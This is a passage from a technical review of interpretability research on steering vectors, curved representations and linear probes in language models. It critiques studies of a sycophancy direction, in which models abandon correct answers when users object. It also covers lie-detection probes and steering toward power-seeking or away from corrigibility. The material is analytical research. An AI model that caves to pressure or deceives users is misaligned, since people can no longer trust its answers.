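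Other work suggests that a model can represent truth and a role's beliefs separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that, for historical roles, a probe for what people of the era believed is nearly orthogonal to a probe for truth, though the paper acknowledges that its truth probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a lie-detection probe that works well across 15 personas, including a flat-earther, an astrologer and a medieval physician. Its average score was 0.945 out of 1 in Gemma 3 27B, the model Lampinen and colleagues used, and 0.964 in Gemma 4 31B. Role-play therefore doesn't make every linear probe fail, although a lie detector and a factuality probe may respond to different things.

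Researchers could test these explanations by training a new probe on activations recorded within the conversation. If the facts could be read along a different direction that also worked outside the conversation, the original probe would have been tracking the speaker. If every direction that worked within the conversation failed outside it, the model's encoding of the facts would have changed.

The effect of steering can also reverse across contexts. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, at the token just before the answer, that pushed the model toward "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering the same way made "No" more likely on chakra questions. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. In Shafran and Geva's terms, this reversal would mean that alignment had changed sign, but Lampinen and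 colleagues didn't measure the Jacobian. They also took this direction from a different token than the factuality direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction controls the answers.

### The cylindrical hypothesis

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use geometry instead of derivatives to explain why the same direction acts differently across inputs. They keep the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction but drop the assumption that independent concepts are orthogonal, since a model has more concepts than dimensions.

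For a particular input, the central axis is defined by the difference between the activation that leads to a fluent answer expressing the target concept and the original activation. This difference is the sum of contributions from many concepts, so the parts of those contributions at right angles to the axis must cancel.

For example, suppose the difference (2,0) is the sum of (1,1) from the target concept and (1,−1) from another concept. The second coordinates cancel, so the axis lies along the first coordinate. The steering vectors (1,0.5) and (1,−0.5) both have a cosine of 0.89 with this axis, but the first points more toward the target concept and the second more toward the other one.

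In a real model, a steering vector can point away from the axis in many directions. Gao and colleagues summarize these directions with a two-dimensional plane at right angles to the axis, called the normal plane. One of the plane's two directions is the off-axis part of the target concept, and the other is the main off-axis direction of the remaining concepts. The sensitive sectors are the angles in this plane at which the target concept outweighs the others. The axis and the normal plane together can be pictured as a cylinder.

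To look for this structure, the researchers optimized steering vectors of 20 different lengths for each input to make the model produce a chosen answer expressing the concept. They used the main direction of variation among the 20 vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane. In Gemma 2B, these three directions accounted for 95% of the variation. However, the optimization started from 20 multiples of the same vector, which already lie on one line, so this result is weaker evidence for the structure than it seems.

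They then measured the loss at points throughout the cylinder. The loss is lower when the model is more likely to produce the chosen answer. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis and by 0.51 around it. In a cylinder built from random directions, the figures were 1.59 and 0.07. The angle around the axis therefore affects the loss more than it does in the random cylinder, but much less than the distance along the axis does.

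### What the cylinder adds

The Jacobian account predicts sectors without assuming any hidden concepts. For a small step off the axis, any smooth loss changes roughly in proportion to cos(θ − θ₀), where θ is the angle of the step and θ₀ is the angle at which the loss rises fastest. The loss therefore falls over half of the circle and rises over the other half. Gao and colleagues use cosines of the same form to derive the sectors from overlapping concepts.

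The main theoretical claim of the cylindrical representation hypothesis is that nobody can reliably predict the sensitive sector from the axis and the steering vector. The proof is sound when only those two are known. When concepts outnumber dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis but have opposite effects off that axis. In conference slides titled *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) concludes that overall trends are reliable but outcomes for single inputs are not.

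However, someone with access to the model has more information than two vectors. They can account for the later layers by computing the Jacobian, which gives the direction of a small push's effect on each input. Shafran and Geva used it to choose positions, showing that it can improve steering in practice.

In one test, Gao and colleagues checked whether pairs of inputs for the same concept with similar axes also needed similar steering strengths before the concept appeared. The correlation was −0.034 and not statistically significant, and a test on Qwen 2.5 14B gave a similar result. Both accounts are consistent with this, since the Jacobian can differ between inputs with similar axes.

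The hypothesis does predict a trade-off that the three factors don't. A larger off-axis component should make the concept appear at a lower steering strength but also make the text break down sooner. The three factors concern only the probability of the concept's tokens, not whether the text stays coherent.

Gao and colleagues tested this by removing the off-axis part of the steering vectors in steps. As predicted, when they removed more of it, the concept appeared later and the text stayed coherent at higher strengths. But removing part of a vector also shortens it, and a shorter vector would have both effects regardless of the geometry. Replacing the removed part with a random off-axis vector of the same length would show whether the direction of the removed part matters.

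## When is a representation curved or multi-dimensional?

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation. This suits a concept whose values lie along a line, but a straight line can't keep the days of the week in order and also put Sunday next to Monday. Gao and colleagues still assume one fixed direction for each concept, but the values of a concept like this need more than one dimension.

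### Three ways to fill several dimensions

A concept that seems to need two dimensions may consist of independent one-dimensional features. Location is roughly like this, because knowing a place's latitude barely helps predict its longitude. One steering vector for latitude and another for longitude would be enough to steer location.

A concept may also need a flat subspace, such as a plane, that doesn't split into independent parts. Activations fill an area of the plane, and a point halfway between two values is usually valid too, so we can move between values in a straight line. But we have to choose a direction within the plane for each change.

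Finally, the activations may lie on a curve inside the subspace. The point halfway along a straight line between the activations for two values can then be one the model never produces. Moving an activation from one value to another therefore requires attention to the intermediate points as well as the endpoint.

Counting dimensions can't distinguish between two independent features, a filled disc and a circle, because all three span two dimensions. The cones of refusal directions don't identify the structure either, because they describe which vectors work for steering, not where the activations lie.

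### A test for features that don't split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a statistical test for bundles. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a,b) = p(a)p(b).
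- Mixture: a and b are never active on the same input, as with "poodle" and "beagle" in a feature for dog breeds.

In an earlier example, a behavior put activations along one axis for half of the requests and along a second axis for the other half. By this definition, that mixture is two one-dimensional features. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are not independent. If the first is 1, the second must be 0. No rotation makes them independent, since rotating a circle gives the same circle.

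Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the coordinates under any rotation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that any one projection puts close to zero. A feature is a good candidate for being irreducible if its separability index is high and its mixture index is low.

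To find candidates, the researchers grouped sparse autoencoder directions with high cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from each group alone. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on their test out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2. But the researchers had already picked out these three by eye, and another way of combining the scores put months at 105th. The test therefore seems better at confirming a circle than at finding one. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

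They accept that the circles are still linear in the broader sense and object only to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

### Calendar arithmetic

The two scores describe how activations are arranged, not whether the model uses that arrangement. Engels and colleagues therefore gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months but correctly answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

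For Mistral and Llama, the researchers trained a probe that maps the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle. They moved that point to a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, so later layers can get the day from the circle alone. The experiment doesn't show that the circle is necessary, because averaging the rest of the activation would also have erased any second copy of the day.

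When the researchers moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended on the angle. Putting "very early on" before a day shifted the activation toward the previous day, and "very late on" shifted it toward the next. This suggests that the representation is a continuous curve, since positions between the seven days are also meaningful.

### Steering around the week

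Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Neighboring days are 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart, so Monday and Thursday are about 154° apart. The midpoint of the straight path between them lies

cos(77.1°) ≈ 0.22

from the center. Its nearest days are Tuesday and Wednesday, each 0.81 away, which is almost as far as those two are from each other (0.87). So the midpoint is close to no particular day. Over short stretches, the curve hardly matters. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the center, which is nearly on the circle.

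If later layers respond only to the angle, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, but each takes up only about 14% of it, compared with a third of the path along the circle.

There is also no fixed vector for "one day later". The Monday-to-Tuesday and Thursday-to-Friday vectors have a cosine of −0.90. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday gives a point that is still closest in angle to Thursday, but 1.76 from the center. Because seven steps lead back to the start, the seven one-day vectors add up to zero, so a difference-in-means vector built from all of them would also be zero.

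A single direction is still enough to detect Monday or steer toward it, but not to identify which day is represented or to move each day forward by one. Projecting onto Monday's own direction gives 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for every other day, so a threshold of 0.8 detects Monday perfectly. Adding 2.5 times that direction to any day's vector brings it closer in angle to Monday than to any other day.

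### Distance along a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, work out what distances on such a curve mean. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the number of days between two dates. Each value corresponds to a unit vector, and nearby values have similar vectors. Their main assumption is that over short distances d, cosine similarity falls in proportion to d²:

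cosine ≈ 1 − c·d².

The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2 × cosine, which here equals 2c·d². A short step of length d in the concept therefore has length √(2c)·d in activation space. Any path along the curve is made of such steps, so its length is √(2c) times the corresponding length in the concept. This proportionality holds only for distances measured along the curve. On the weekday circle, Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is along the circle, but only 2.2 times as far in a straight line.

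For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distance. Years in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than older ones. The correlation reached 0.99 when Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year. They tried this scale after the plain one had failed, so this result is weaker evidence than the one for dates. They also estimated distances by moving between neighboring points, and warn that this method can wrongly cut across the curve instead of following it.

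The paper also suggests why a model might bend a representation. Later layers read activations through weighted sums. If the values z lie along a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with z, so it can't single out a value in the middle. If the model stores (z, z²) instead, the weights (2a, −1) give

2az − z² = a² − (z − a)²,

which is highest at z = a. A curve through more dimensions allows more complicated functions. Accordingly, Modell and colleagues found that Mistral's weekday and month circles also bend in a third dimension, which flat plots hide.

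### Curves in activations and in answers

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether steering works better along the curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer, reduced these averages to 64 dimensions, and drew a smooth curve through them.

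They fitted a second curve to the square roots of the model's output probabilities. They used square roots because the ordinary distance between them is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. When the answer is Friday, most of the probability goes to Friday and most of the rest to nearby days, so the outputs for the days of the week also form a loop.

The table shows how well distances between activations, measured along the curve or in a straight line, correlate with distances along the output curve. The last two columns show how far the outputs strayed from the output curve during steering.

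| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, curved steering | Departure, straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The high correlations along the curve come partly from the method, because the researchers drew both curves through the averages in an order they already knew. Suppose the 26 letters were unrelated points, all equally far apart. A curve through them in alphabetical order would still put C and Q 14 steps apart in both the activations and the outputs, so the two sets of distances would match almost perfectly. The straight-line correlations are better evidence about the activations. The 0.89 for weekdays shows that the calendar order is present in the activations, but the 0.36 for ages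 could come from a tightly wound curve or from loosely related points.

To steer the model, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 points in sequence between the average activations for two answers, following either a fitted curve or a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answer moved through the intermediate days in order. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single day. A curve that joined unrelated points in calendar order would also produce this contrast. Fitting the curve without one day and checking whether it still passes near that day's average would help rule this out.

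Searching from outputs back to activations gives more convincing evidence. The researchers chose a path along the output curve and used optimization to find activations that would produce those outputs. For weekdays, months and letters, the paths they found matched the fitted activation curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the R² was 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line. The search didn't aim for the fitted curve, although it took place in a subspace chosen from the same activations.

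A representation can also be both curved and two-dimensional. In another test, the model saw sequences of arbitrary words produced by random steps on a 5 × 5 grid. Its activations formed a dome-like surface with two coordinates. Steering along one coordinate changed only the row, and steering along the other changed only the column.

In all these experiments, the straight and curved paths have the same endpoints, so the curve doesn't help someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday. The curve matters when someone wants to stop at a point in between. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether behaviors such as refusal and sycophancy have a comparable geometry.

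### Beliefs about a list of numbers

Curvature can also make steering unintentionally change another property. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.2 1B reads a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one closely match that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve.

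Sarfati and colleagues steered the model from a mean of 300 toward 700. On the straight path, the predictions were spread much too widely by the time their mean reached 500, while on the curved path the spread stayed close to 100. Similarly, a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only on nearby values, though a set of probes could tell nine different means apart with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer.

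However, the wide predictions aren't necessarily unnatural. When the mean of the numbers in the list switched from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight path may therefore leave the curve but still lead to activations like those that normally occur when the model is unsure of the mean. Even then, the wider predictions would be an unwanted side effect.

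### Curved steering for behaviors

Weekdays and number lists are unlike the traits people usually want to steer. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a curved method on eight behaviors in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini. The method adds products of coordinates to each activation, so (x, y) can be extended with x², xy and y². It keeps 20 combinations of these terms and finds the difference in means between the two groups in this new space. It then moves the activation along that difference and converts the result back to activation space. A straight line in the new space usually corresponds to a curve in activation space, so the size and direction of the push depend on the starting point.

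The first four rows below give the largest increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. The last four give the increase in a language model's rating of the trait, on a 100-point scale.

| Behavior | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
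| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humor | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering did better than the straight vector in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In free text, the straight vector did better in four comparisons, curved steering did better in three, and one was a tie.

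The multiple-choice results for Phi seem to reflect a weak baseline more than a strong new method. The straight vector never moved the answers by more than 2.9 points, whereas Panickssery and colleagues used a straight vector in a larger model to raise the probability of the corrigible answer by 26 points. Both of Raval and colleagues' methods multiply a unit vector by a chosen strength, but one unit is a different distance in the two spaces, so the straight vector may have been too short. A fairer comparison would move the activation the same distance with both methods.

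Raval and colleagues argue that steering with a single vector has to compromise between different parts of activation space. When they clustered the activations from non-corrigible examples, the vector from each cluster to its matching positive examples differed from the overall vector, and these local vectors also formed groups. But answer letters could produce the same pattern. In the toy example with answer letters, the differences fall into two groups, one for A and one for B, even though corrigibility is a single direction.

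### What the distortion ratio measures

Their most direct evidence for curved behaviors is a distortion ratio. They trained several autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and then reconstruct the activation from it. They used the decoders to estimate the length of the shortest path between two activations, then divided this length by the straight-line distance between the two codes. They interpret an average ratio near 1 as a sign that the geometry is flat. For the four multiple-choice behaviors, many ratios were well above 1.

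The two distances are in different units, however. If a decoder just multiplies every code by 3 and places the result on a flat plane, every path becomes three times as long, so the ratio is 3 although nothing is curved. Such rescaling is likely because training pushes the codes toward a standard spread, whatever the spread of the activations. Dividing by the straight-line distance between the decoded activations would solve the problem. On the weekday circle, that ratio would be 1.38 for Monday and Thursday, and its maximum, for points on opposite sides, would be 1.57.

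Gaps in the data can raise the ratio too. Raval and colleagues intend their measure to lengthen paths through regions with few activations, where the decoders disagree. For example, two activations in separate clusters might lie 10 units apart on a straight line, with an empty stretch of 8 units between the clusters. If each unit in the gap counts three times, the path has a length of 2 + 24 = 26 and the ratio is 2.6, though again nothing is curved. A dataset that contrasts examples with and without a behavior may well have such a gap. The size of this effect is uncertain because the formula in the paper's main text includes a term for the decoders' variance that the version in the appendix omits.

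So a ratio above 1 need not mean that a behavior is curved, and ratios could differ between behaviors because of how widely their activations spread or how far apart the two groups are. The ratio may still help in deciding when to try curved steering. *PersonaManifold* (2026) applies a similar ratio to pairs of personas. When it is low, the straight and curved paths nearly coincide, so curved steering adds little. A high ratio means that the straight path crosses regions without any observed personas, but a curved path helps only if it can go around them. If an empty region completely separates two clusters, every path between them has to cross it.

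Raval and colleagues also tested their method on artificial activations spread over part of a sphere. On tightly curved spheres, curved steering stayed about three times closer to the data than straight steering, while on nearly flat ones the two methods performed similarly. The method can therefore help when the data are curved, but we can't infer from this test whether the representations of corrigibility or power-seeking are curved.

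### Behaviors with only two values

Researchers usually study a behavior as a yes-or-no contrast, and the best evidence suggests that such a contrast is geometrically flat. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters represent whether an answer is correct, using correct and incorrect answers to the same questions about common misconceptions. Classifying each answer by whether its representation was closer to the average for correct or incorrect answers worked about as well as a trained probe. Giving each group two or three centers instead of one lowered the score by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. Extra centers should have helped if the groups had been strongly bent or split into distant clusters.

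The classification worked best in a subspace of two to eight dimensions, but the boundary between two centers is flat, so the decision still depends on a projection onto one direction. The subspace mainly filters out irrelevant variation, so correctness doesn't necessarily have two to eight independent values. In five models, Cho and colleagues also searched for the smallest part of the activation that they could swap between correct and incorrect answers to flip the predicted label, and one to five dimensions worked best. The number of dimensions in the activations as a whole explained only 18% of the variation in probe quality, which fits the finding that intrinsic dimension is a weak predictor of steerability.

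This flatness holds within one dataset. Probes trained on the misconception questions scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, where guessing would give 0.5. The correctness direction from a fourth dataset had a cosine of only 0.08 with the direction from the misconception questions. One dataset may show only a short stretch of a larger curve, just as neighboring weekdays lie almost on a line. But training on several datasets together raised scores on new datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models, so those models have directions for correctness that work across datasets.

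Steering a yes-or-no behavior may require only a chord, the straight line between two clusters. Adding the difference in means moves the average activation of one cluster to that of the other, whatever lies between them. Curvature becomes a problem if we want a moderate amount of the behavior or push well past the second cluster. It may also matter more for complex changes to a text. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports that across six models, a single direction captured changes of language or output format better than changes in how a text frames an argument, which depend more on context.

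Researchers can hardly detect a curve from a dataset with only two groups, because a straight line can always join two averages. The clearest curves so far are for days, months, years, ages and numerical estimates, whose order researchers knew in advance. Sycophancy might also lie on a curve, running from mild politeness to open flattery. To find out, researchers would need examples at several levels and would have to check whether the middle levels lie near the straight line between the two extremes.

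## How should a single-direction claim be tested?

Chat models sometimes give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. This kind of sycophancy is a good test case because the same researchers have looked for a direction behind it in two studies. They set the criteria for success in advance and got different results for small and large models.

### A direction that disappeared on new questions

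*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, September 2026) tested Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B on trivia questions. The model answered, the user objected, and the model answered again. The user expressed plain doubt, claimed to be an expert, was upset, or said that everyone else disagreed. Episodes that began with a correct answer counted as flips if the model switched to a wrong one and as holds if it kept the correct one. Qwen flipped in 41.8% of these episodes and Llama in 43.1%.

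A simple text search can undercount flips. It would score a reply such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus" as a hold because the reply contains the correct answer, Mars. Aamir and Bin Adil used another language model to judge each reply's final answer, which raised the measured flip rates by about 18 and 24 percentage points.

They recorded the activation just before the second answer and took the difference in means between flips and holds as the direction. In a pilot with 52 episodes from Qwen, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the same episodes used to calculate it, but only 0.53 on questions that had played no part in the calculation. AUROC is a ranking score on which guessing gives 0.5.

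A difference-in-means vector can separate its own training data even when there is nothing to find. Suppose two groups of n activations are pure noise that varies equally in d dimensions. The group averages still differ by chance, and each activation has pulled its own group's average toward itself. Along the resulting vector, d′ is about

√(2d/n)

for these activations and 0 for new ones. With 26 activations in each group and Qwen's 1,536 dimensions, this is about 11, which means near-perfect separation. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the effect is smaller, but it was evidently enough to produce the 0.81.

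### What each safeguard rules out

Models may also give in more often on obscure questions, so the difference between all flips and all holds could represent obscurity. Suppose one coordinate is 4 for an obscure question and 0 for a familiar one, and nothing in the activation represents giving in. If the model flips on three of four objections to the obscure question and one of four to the familiar one, the coordinate averages 3 for flips and 1 for holds. To avoid this, Aamir and Bin Adil compared flips with holds within each question and averaged the differences over questions. In this example, both differences are 0.

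For scoring, they left out one question at a time, recalculated the direction from the others, and applied it to the one left out. They left out whole questions rather than single episodes because episodes about the same question share most of their text.

Twenty random shuffles of the flip and hold labels within each question showed what scores to expect by chance. For Qwen, the shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.504 with a standard deviation of 0.035. The threshold was two standard deviations above the average, or 0.574. The real labels scored 0.582 at the best layer, barely above the threshold. Llama's best score was 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581.

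Even Qwen's small excess may be due to chance, because the threshold is for a single layer and the score is the best of 28 layers. If the layers were independent, at least one would pass by chance nearly half the time. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the true probability is lower, but still higher than the about 2% for one layer.

A negative result could also mean that the method doesn't work. As a positive control, Aamir and Bin Adil applied the same method to prompts with and without an objection, and it separated them perfectly in both models. This rules out a gross error. But the two kinds of prompt are easy to separate because they contain different text, so the control doesn't show that the method would find a weak direction.

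Finally, they had decided beforehand that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 as well as a score above the shuffled-label threshold. The 0.70 cutoff was a judgment call, but fixing it in advance kept them from lowering it after seeing the results. They found no direction that met both requirements in either model. The study looked only for a single direction, and only at the last token before the reply, so small models may still have some representation of giving in.

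### Eight models

In November, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) extended the test to eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 568 questions and five wordings of each type of objection. The table shows the AUROC at each model's best layer and how ablating the direction changed the flip rate in the three models where this was tested.

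| Model | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Change in flip rate, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.678 | 0.686 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.617 | 0.572 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.720 | 0.618 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.569 | 0.559 | not tested |
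| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.655 | 0.603 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

All three models with at least 7 billion parameters reached 0.70, and none of the smaller ones did. But the boundary is less sharp than it looks, because Llama 8B passed by only 0.01 and each direction came from at most 84 questions, since only questions with both a flip and a hold counted. Qwen 14B may have scored lower than Qwen 7B because it gave in less often and so supplied fewer flips. The Llama models also provide little independent evidence about size, since Meta made the two smaller ones by pruning the 8B model and training them partly on its outputs.

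The design has a confound that shuffling can't detect. Each question was paired with each type of objection only once, so when a model flipped in one trial and held in another on the same question, the objections were always of different types. If plain doubt causes more flips than emotional appeals, as it did in Qwen 7B, the direction may partly detect the type of objection. Shuffling the labels also breaks the link between type and outcome, so a direction that detected only the type could still outperform the shuffled labels. As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil calculated a separate direction for each type. Within each model, every pair of these directions had a positive cosine, but the lowest in Qwen 7B was only 0.10. Testing each question with several wordings of the same type of objection would reduce the problem.

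Genadi and colleagues detected the same behavior almost perfectly in Gemma 3 4B, but they relied partly on the model's apology, which appears only after the second answer has begun. Aamir and Bin Adil took their readings before the second answer began. Predicting a flip is harder than recognizing one in progress, which may explain much of the gap between the two results.

Aamir and Bin Adil also searched the attention heads, and their results show how searching many places can produce a high score by chance. The best of Qwen 7B's 784 heads scored 0.840. With shuffled labels, the best head still exceeded 0.821 in 5% of runs, so a best score of 0.80 would have meant little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. They tested many points in the scan without correcting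 for the number of tests, and some points appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

### Ablation on held-out questions

A direction can predict flips with a good AUROC even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses it, Aamir and Bin Adil removed the direction at every layer while the model answered questions they had not used to find it. In Qwen 7B, the flip rate fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 27%. In Llama 8B, it didn't fall, and the interval excludes a drop as large as Qwen's.

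The paper concludes that the margin by which a direction passes the 0.70 threshold predicts whether ablating it will work. This conclusion is based on only three models, and Qwen 1.5B adds little support because its interval includes a drop of 4.8 points. Ablation in Qwen 14B was also planned but was postponed to limit spending.

Qwen 1.5B served as the negative control, but a control within Qwen 7B would be more informative. A fair one would ablate unrelated directions along which activations vary as much as they do along the tested direction. Random directions would be too easy a test, because activations vary little along a typical random direction and removing it changes almost nothing.

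An effect of five points is also small compared with the uncertainty in the labels. Running a model at lower numerical precision changed about one label in ten, so Aamir and Bin Adil ran everything at full precision. The judge agreed with one of the researchers on 81% of a sample of 200 replies.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A direction is sufficient for a behavior if adding it produces the behavior, and necessary if the behavior can't occur without it. Both can hold to a degree. In Qwen 7B, about three quarters of the flips still occurred after ablation, so the direction contributes to giving in but isn't necessary for most of it. Aamir and Bin Adil didn't try adding the direction, so we don't know whether it is sufficient.

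Both kinds of evidence exist for a model's output language. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) recorded activations for thousands of sentences and their translations. At each layer, Srivastav found the main directions of variation and kept the one that best separated the two languages. Qwen 3.5 2B normally answered English prompts with almost no Chinese, but adding this direction at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%. A random vector of the same length raised it to only 2.7%. Four larger models from four different families also switched completely from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English, each way in at least one setting.

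The random vector is an important control because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model, as happened with Qwen in Kelkar and colleagues' study. Researchers also need to check that the steered text is still useful. On 200 science questions, a moderate push made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time, and it still answered 80.5% correctly, down from 92% without steering. With a strong push, it reasoned in Chinese every time but gave no valid answers.

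The ablation results are less clear. When Qwen was writing Chinese, ablating the direction in an early or middle layer left the share of Chinese characters near its usual 89%. Ablating it at the last layer cut the share to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English. Srivastav interprets this as the model falling back on English, not as proof that the direction is necessary for language identity. The model still wrote in a recognizable language, so something other than this direction must also be able to determine the output language, even if it is only a built-in default.

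Srivastav also ablated only one layer at a time. This makes the results for early layers hard to interpret, because later layers may be able to restore the language signal from the rest of the text. Aamir and Bin Adil prevented this for their direction by removing it at every layer.

### When ablation misses a direction that the model uses

Redundancy can hide a direction's role. If a model has two separate routes to refusal, for example, ablating either one alone has no effect, so researchers who test them one at a time might conclude that neither matters.

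A model's redundant pathways can also make up for a part that researchers have disabled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses this "hydra effect". GPT-2, for example, has attention heads that copy names to the output, and others that take over when those heads are disabled.

The lack of an effect in Llama 8B therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the direction. Ablating several directions together can reveal redundancy. But removing more of the activation also does more damage to the model in general, so the experiment needs a control that removes an equal amount elsewhere.

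### When an intervention uses a dormant pathway

An intervention can also change the output in the expected way through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input, x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0×h₁ + 2×h₂ + 1×h₃ = x.

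The third unit carries the signal. The first also contains x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Makelov and colleagues use activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1,0,1). We replace their projection on (1,1,0) with the projection from a run on input 5, where the units are (5,0,5). This adds 2 to each of the first two units and gives (3,2,1). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5, as it would be for input 5. The direction seems to carry the signal to the output, although neither of its units normally does. If we instead replace both units with their values from the second run, we get (5,0,1), and the output stays at 1.

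They found the same problem in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They used gradient descent to find directions that would make the model prefer the wrong name. In the MLP of one layer (the part without attention), patching one direction removed 46.7% of the preference for the right name, but patching all the MLP's hidden units made that preference 8% stronger. The direction evidently depended on a normally dormant pathway.

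A direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Patching it removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model favored the wrong name on average. Patching the whole residual stream at that point removed 123.6%. Further checks showed that this direction was similar to the one the name-copying heads read.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling the MLP result an illusion. They see such cases as ordinary for representations spread over many units. They also criticize the test that removes the part of a direction that later layers can't read and checks whether the rest still works. They calculate that, under this test, even the third unit in the tiny network would keep only 20% of its effect.

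However, this figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, the full effect returns. But the misleading direction, (1,1,0), then passes the test too, because all that remains of any direction is the one combination of units that affects the output. So the rescaled test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Replacing whole units can, if the units are a meaningful way to divide the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this division is arbitrary in the tiny network, but an MLP and a residual stream are separate parts of a real model.

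*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the tiny network, patching along (1,1,0) adds 4 to the output, patching along (1,−1,0) subtracts 4, and patching both changes nothing.

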